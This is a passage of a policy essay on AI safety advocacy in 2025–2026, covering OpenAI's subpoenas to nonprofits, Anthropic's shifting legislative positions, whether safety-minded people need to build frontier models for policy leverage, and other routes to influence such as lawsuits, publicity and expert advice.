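The charge is more convincing about the lenient federal bill that Anthropic drafted a year later, but most of that bill's benefits would have gone to all large developers, not just Anthropic. Sacks was also accusing a company that had criticized the administration's policy, and most of Anthropic's competitors wanted the alternative he preferred, a light federal standard that overrides state laws.

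### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's suspicions were about Musk, who had sued the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the plan. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin made this public in October. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of the bill.

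OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had chosen to get involved in the case. He said it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group and whether it was working with a competitor. Subpoenas are also a normal way to collect evidence in a lawsuit.

Calvin accepted that OpenAI could ask Encode about Musk, but he objected to its other requests. He said Encode had no funding from Musk and had never communicated with him about the case. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who also received a subpoena, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him. But he said OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

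Kwon's question about funding was fair, particularly since the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders, had once taken money from Musk. But a ten-year-old donation to a funder is a very weak connection, and OpenAI hasn't published evidence that Musk directed any of these groups. It's also hard to see why OpenAI needed an advocate's messages to legislators for a lawsuit about its own structure. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

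Whatever OpenAI intended, demands like these are a far greater burden for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI. They may also discourage current and former employees from talking to advocates, who would then have less of the inside information that made them persuasive.

### When advocates and Anthropic disagree

Encode and the parent group of Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic was asking state senator Scott Wiener to soften it. In 2025 they and Anthropic both supported SB 53, but the sponsors had already backed a version with audits when Anthropic endorsed the one without them. Encode's Nathan Calvin publicly attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill within days of its leak in October 2026.

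The Secure AI Project has also taken its own position on preemption. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Transformer in May 2026 that safety advocates wouldn't accept "a weak deal", and that stronger state laws gave them more to bargain with. Anthropic's draft would have overridden many of those laws.

Encode was willing to embarrass Anthropic over a bill that mattered a great deal to the company, even though Anthropic's employees are probably among Encode's more natural donors. That is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't control Encode. Public Citizen, which has no evident ties to any developer, went further and sued Anthropic along with its competitors.

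Public First Action hasn't faced as clear a test of its independence. Its aims overlap with Anthropic's, and it isn't clear whether the group has ever publicly opposed a bill that Anthropic wanted. This overlap doesn't mean that Anthropic directs the group, since donors usually choose groups that already agree with them.

But donors still influence which groups grow, even if they only fund groups that already agree with them. If Anthropic's employees become much richer and give mostly to organisations that want audits and transparency, those organisations will be able to hire more lobbyists than the ones that want to stop frontier development. Legislators would then hear more often from advocates whose demands Anthropic can accept, even if all of those advocates are free to say what they like.

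## Whether safety groups need to build models to have policy leverage

Anthropic could take its draft federal bill straight to congressional offices. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk conclude from such access that they need their own frontier developer. Hashim describes this idea as a big part of Anthropic's stated strategy: a company that leads on AI gets "a seat at the table in Washington" and can use it to argue for adequate rules.

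The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Strong rules on frontier AI need the support of at least one frontier developer.
2. Only a developer run by people who worry about catastrophic risk will give that support.
3. Politicians will listen to such a developer only if it stays at the frontier.
4. So some people who worry about catastrophic risk should build frontier models.

Anthropic's own statements come close to most of this. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's account of how its models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier". They add that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence on "policy issues and industry norms". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful company can succeed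 and its rivals then have to compete on safety. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also lists advocacy to policymakers among its goals, alongside security, safeguards and alignment.

In October 2026 Amodei defended the strategy in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that the strategy works far better when the company following it is "at the frontier". One of Calvin's complaints was about Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that better.

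*Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies Anthropic's decision to build large models mainly by the research they allow, rather than by policy influence. It argues that some dangers might appear only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic might therefore still be worth having for its research even if building models gave it no policy influence.

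### Do strong rules need a developer's support?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without support from any frontier developer, so the first premise, that advocates need such support to win, is wrong about legislatures. It is more accurate about governors and about particular provisions, such as the Illinois audits.

Even where support helps, one friendly developer may not be enough. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played "a key role" in SB 53, had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, and was "not the limiting factor". If that's accurate, Anthropic took part in the negotiations and still didn't get the bill it wanted. His account is hard to check because the negotiations took place in private.

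A friendly developer can also ask for too little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had focused on measures like transparency laws, which weren't enough but "felt like all that was possible". In June 2025, though, New York's legislators voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Hochul then removed the ban, so Amodei may have been right about what could become law, but someone had to ask for more to find out.

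### Does the support have to come from a safety-focused company?

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which refutes the second premise as stated. In September 2026, Altman joined Amodei in calling for AI development to slow down, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. By December, OpenAI had its own proposals for a slowdown, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

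The premise still holds in a weaker form, since a safety-focused company may back rules earlier than other developers and back stricter ones. Anthropic supported the earlier Illinois bill a month before OpenAI endorsed its successor, and it is the only frontier developer known to support the Massachusetts evaluations. OpenAI might also have held out longer in Illinois if it could have said that no leading developer could accept audits.

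But Anthropic is the only example of such a company. Its founders' worry about catastrophe could explain its positions, but so could its interest in protecting its reputation for safety. If reputation is the explanation, a developer with different founders could acquire the same motive.

We also learn little from a developer's support for a policy unless the developer has to give something up. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety practices on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. We couldn't conclude from Meta's signature that it had become an ally of Encode.

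The second premise may also harm the company that believes it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who worked at Anthropic for almost two years, argues that the company's case for racing depends on distrusting its competitors. If OpenAI is reasonably well-intentioned, Anthropic has more difficulty justifying its own speed on safety grounds. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep a low opinion of OpenAI, and Zarkesh thinks this has made cooperation between the companies harder. The same incentive could also make Anthropic slow to notice improvements in the industry's behaviour, which it was founded partly to bring about.

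### Does a developer have to be at the frontier?

To have policy leverage, a developer needs to be large enough for the rules to cover it, but it doesn't need to be ahead of other developers. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was useful because the law would apply to Anthropic, so the company could credibly say that compliance was feasible. A developer six months behind the leaders could have said the same. Meta and xAI also have no trouble getting a hearing, wherever they rank among developers.

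Leading probably helps in some ways. Legislators want to know what the most advanced models can do, and the company that has just trained one can tell them. Other developers are also more likely to copy the safety practices of a company that is ahead of them. But Amodei's phrase "at the frontier" covers both keeping up with other leading developers and pulling ahead of them, and most of these benefits would come from keeping up.

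According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Anthropic has also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, a change Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility.

Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with some decisions that involved sacrifice, including delaying its next large training run and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. So a company that values its place at the frontier can still slow down. But Zarkesh was bothered by how much justification Anthropic seemed to require for any decision that risked putting it behind.

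Leading the field also makes a company's advice easier to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, however sincere Amodei may be. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

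### Does support shrink as revenue grows?

Anthropic has so far supported more safety rules as its revenue has grown enormously, although one might expect a richer company to care less about such rules because it has more to lose. It had mixed feelings about SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed a disclosure law in 2025, and supported audits and independent evaluations in 2026. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later endorsed SB 315. Public worry about AI and the number of serious incidents also rose over the same period, so revenue may have had nothing to do with these changes.

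The effect of revenue probably depends on the rule. A $5 million audit is 1% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. A rule that delays a new model costs more as the company grows. If a 60-day delay means 60 days of lost sales, it costs about $100 million for a model that would have earned $600 million in a year, and about $10 billion for one that would have earned $60 billion.

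Growing developers should therefore find it easier to accept disclosure and audits, and harder to accept a government that can stop a release. Anthropic's leaked draft fits this pattern well, since it required regular outside evaluations but made it very difficult to block a model. Amodei's November plan doesn't fit, because it would let the government block risky training. Supporting that power in an essay is easier than supporting it in a bill, so Anthropic's position on legislation that grants it will be the real test.

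Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, suggests a different link between revenue and support. On this view, Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating, so it has a commercial reason to want regulation. This would make Anthropic a reliable supporter of rules that keep out new competitors, but not of rules that restrain the leading developers, which matter more to most safety advocates.

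### Would legislators need a friendly developer if fewer companies were racing?

A developer's endorsement is valuable partly because developers are racing each other. Developers tell politicians that strict rules will let a rival, another state or China get ahead, and a developer that supports the rules anyway weakens this argument. If fewer companies were racing, politicians would hear the argument less often, and there would be less need for a developer to rebut it.

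Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably. It pushed the frontier, it increased the pressure on OpenAI and Google, and Chinese companies used its models' outputs to train their own. If so, Anthropic's endorsements partly make up for a problem it made worse.

Still, the race would have continued without Anthropic, and legislators would have faced OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers with one fewer ally. Fewer competitors might also have found it easier to agree on a common position. A single dominant developer would be the worst case for advocates in this respect, because they couldn't play it off against a rival, and legislators would depend on it for information. So it isn't clear that a slightly smaller industry would have led to stronger laws, though a much smaller one with less fear of losing the race might have.

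### Using an endorsement and building a company to get one

Anthropic already exists, and asking it to support a bill doesn't make it larger or its models more dangerous. Its support might help. Advocates usually have to accept the changes it wants in the text to get that support, but they can refuse if it asks for too much.

Founding a developer to obtain endorsements requires raising billions of dollars, hiring people who might otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere, and training models that could themselves cause a catastrophe. The founders also get credit only for support that other developers wouldn't have given. If an endorsement would raise a good bill's chances by ten percentage points, but there was an even chance that another company would have offered an equally useful one, the founders' contribution is five points.

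For someone joining an existing developer, the policy benefit is tiny. Suppose the company's endorsement again raises a bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and one more researcher raises the chance of endorsement by a tenth of a percentage point. That researcher then raises the bill's chance of passing by a hundredth of a percentage point. These figures are invented, but it's hard to believe that anyone who trains models at Anthropic changed its position on SB 53. A senior executive or a member of the policy team might have more influence. In October 2026, for example, one of them could have talked the company out of circulating its draft bill.

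Most people who join a developer for safety reasons don't rely on the policy argument. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). People disagree sharply about whether the research itself justifies joining. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the safety research done at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it argues that a developer will use such research to make its models more capable wherever it can, and that one extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much.

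### Bengio's advice to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who had helped lead the drafting of the EU code, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers (Bengio, 2026). He argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with the aim of shipping the next model. He rejects executives' claim that they must go on because a rival or China would otherwise win the race, since he thinks no company or country is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to develop. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to.

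Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. For years he himself believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others are doing the same.

Bengio also doesn't tell people to stop building AI. He wants them to work at places like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His advice offers a third option besides lobbying from outside and joining the commercial race, though he is also openly recruiting for his own nonprofit.

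LawZero's funding is a serious limitation. Calvin put Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, more than 2,000 times LawZero's government funding. LawZero may not need a frontier model to show that a safer design works, but developers may not want to adopt the design if they have moved much further ahead by then. Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions more.

People at the companies often reply to calls like Bengio's that someone less careful would take their place. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because others will carry on if they stop, but they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. The reply is most convincing for a safety researcher whose successor would let more problems through. It's less convincing for someone who makes models more capable, because a successor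 with different beliefs would do much the same work. If good successors are hard to find, leaving also slows the company down.

Amodei's broader answer, in his November essay, is that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, at least while many companies are able to build it. If so, it would be bad if everyone who takes the risks seriously left those choices to others. This is a good argument for staying if you make such choices. For most employees, the argument's strength depends on whether the people who make them will listen, and Zarkesh's experience isn't encouraging.

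A mass departure would also hurt policy efforts. Legislators take Anthropic seriously partly because it employs people who are visibly worried. If those people left, Anthropic might endorse fewer bills, and legislators might give its endorsements less weight. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that the same credibility is dangerous because it helps companies recruit idealistic researchers and lobby politicians. Both points are right, since Anthropic used its credibility to support SB 53 and, a year later, to promote a federal bill that would have overridden it.

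Benton left without giving up on influencing the companies, and joined the evaluation group METR. Benton doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. METR gives outsiders a way to see this, although it still needs the companies' permission.

Employees may have more influence if they act together. One resignation does a company little harm, but a whole team's credible threat to leave could win a concession and let the team keep its access. That leverage might not last, because a walkout would do less harm as models take on more of the research. According to Calvin's list, Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

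### Leverage that needs no models

Outside advocates can draft bills, but they need people who know the subject and have time to answer a legislator's questions. There are surprisingly few such people. Moses cites an estimate of 15 full-time staff working on AI safety legislation in California. In November 2026, Moses assumed that somebody was drafting a bill to require safety measures before a company trains or releases stronger models, but didn't know who. Drafting a bill doesn't give advocates control over later versions, as Hochul's rewrite showed.

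In California, advocates can also formally sponsor a bill. Sponsors recruit other supporters, keep legislators informed and stay involved after a defeat, which mattered after the veto of SB 1047. But they can't make a governor sign, and a sponsor that badly wants a law may end up defending concessions it would rather not have made.

Publicity can reach far more people than any lobbyist. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "playing with our lives". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's posts, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and within days published his first essay on slowing down. He wrote in the essay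 that he had been coming round to this view for months, so Coxon may have affected its timing more than its content.

Anthropic still didn't stop building models, and a company can defuse a criticism by agreeing with it. People also lose interest unless someone has a specific demand ready. In October the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The campaign at least gives worried people something to ask for, though an international agreement is much harder to get than a state law.

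Lawsuits let advocates act without persuading a legislature or a governor, and Public Citizen and its allies are trying this approach. But lawsuits are slow and may fail, and the advocates' opponents can use the courts too. The Justice Department's task force can challenge state AI laws in court, and OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand Encode's private messages.

Elections let advocates support the legislators who take risks for them. The results are unpredictable, and much of the safety side's money has come from developers and their employees. Advocates might also be choosing the wrong races. The best-known fight was over a seat in Congress, but governors vetoed or rewrote the strictest state bills. California's new governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably matter more to the next round of state rules than any one member of Congress.

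People without models have come closest to writing the rules themselves by giving expert advice. Independent experts drafted the EU code, and Newsom's working group gave SB 53 its main provisions. Bengio, who has no frontier model, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, as the chief executives Amodei and Altman also did. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told its members that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions.

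Governments don't have to follow experts' advice. California dropped its audits even though Newsom's experts favoured independent evaluation. Bengio's letter cites the American plan of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which collapsed within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would leave the arms race first. Experts also depend on what the companies disclose, and Benton warns that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

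Finally, advocates can make developers compete for credibility. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that made him doubt its commitment to safety. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as strong biological safeguards and the delayed release of Mythos, and accepted that three of Calvin's examples were mistakes. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which Zarkesh says are among the most closely guarded information at any frontier developer. Zarkesh considers this a conciliatory gesture to competitors, and suspects that OpenAI may also prefer a limit on AI progress based on a measure that suits it.

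This is Amodei's race to the top, with outsiders judging the developers. It works only on developers that want to be seen as safe, and outsiders with little access can mistake a promise that demands little of a developer for one that demands a lot. It's also the only kind of leverage on this list that requires a company that both builds models and cares about the criticism. That company doesn't have to be Anthropic, and its critics can work elsewhere.
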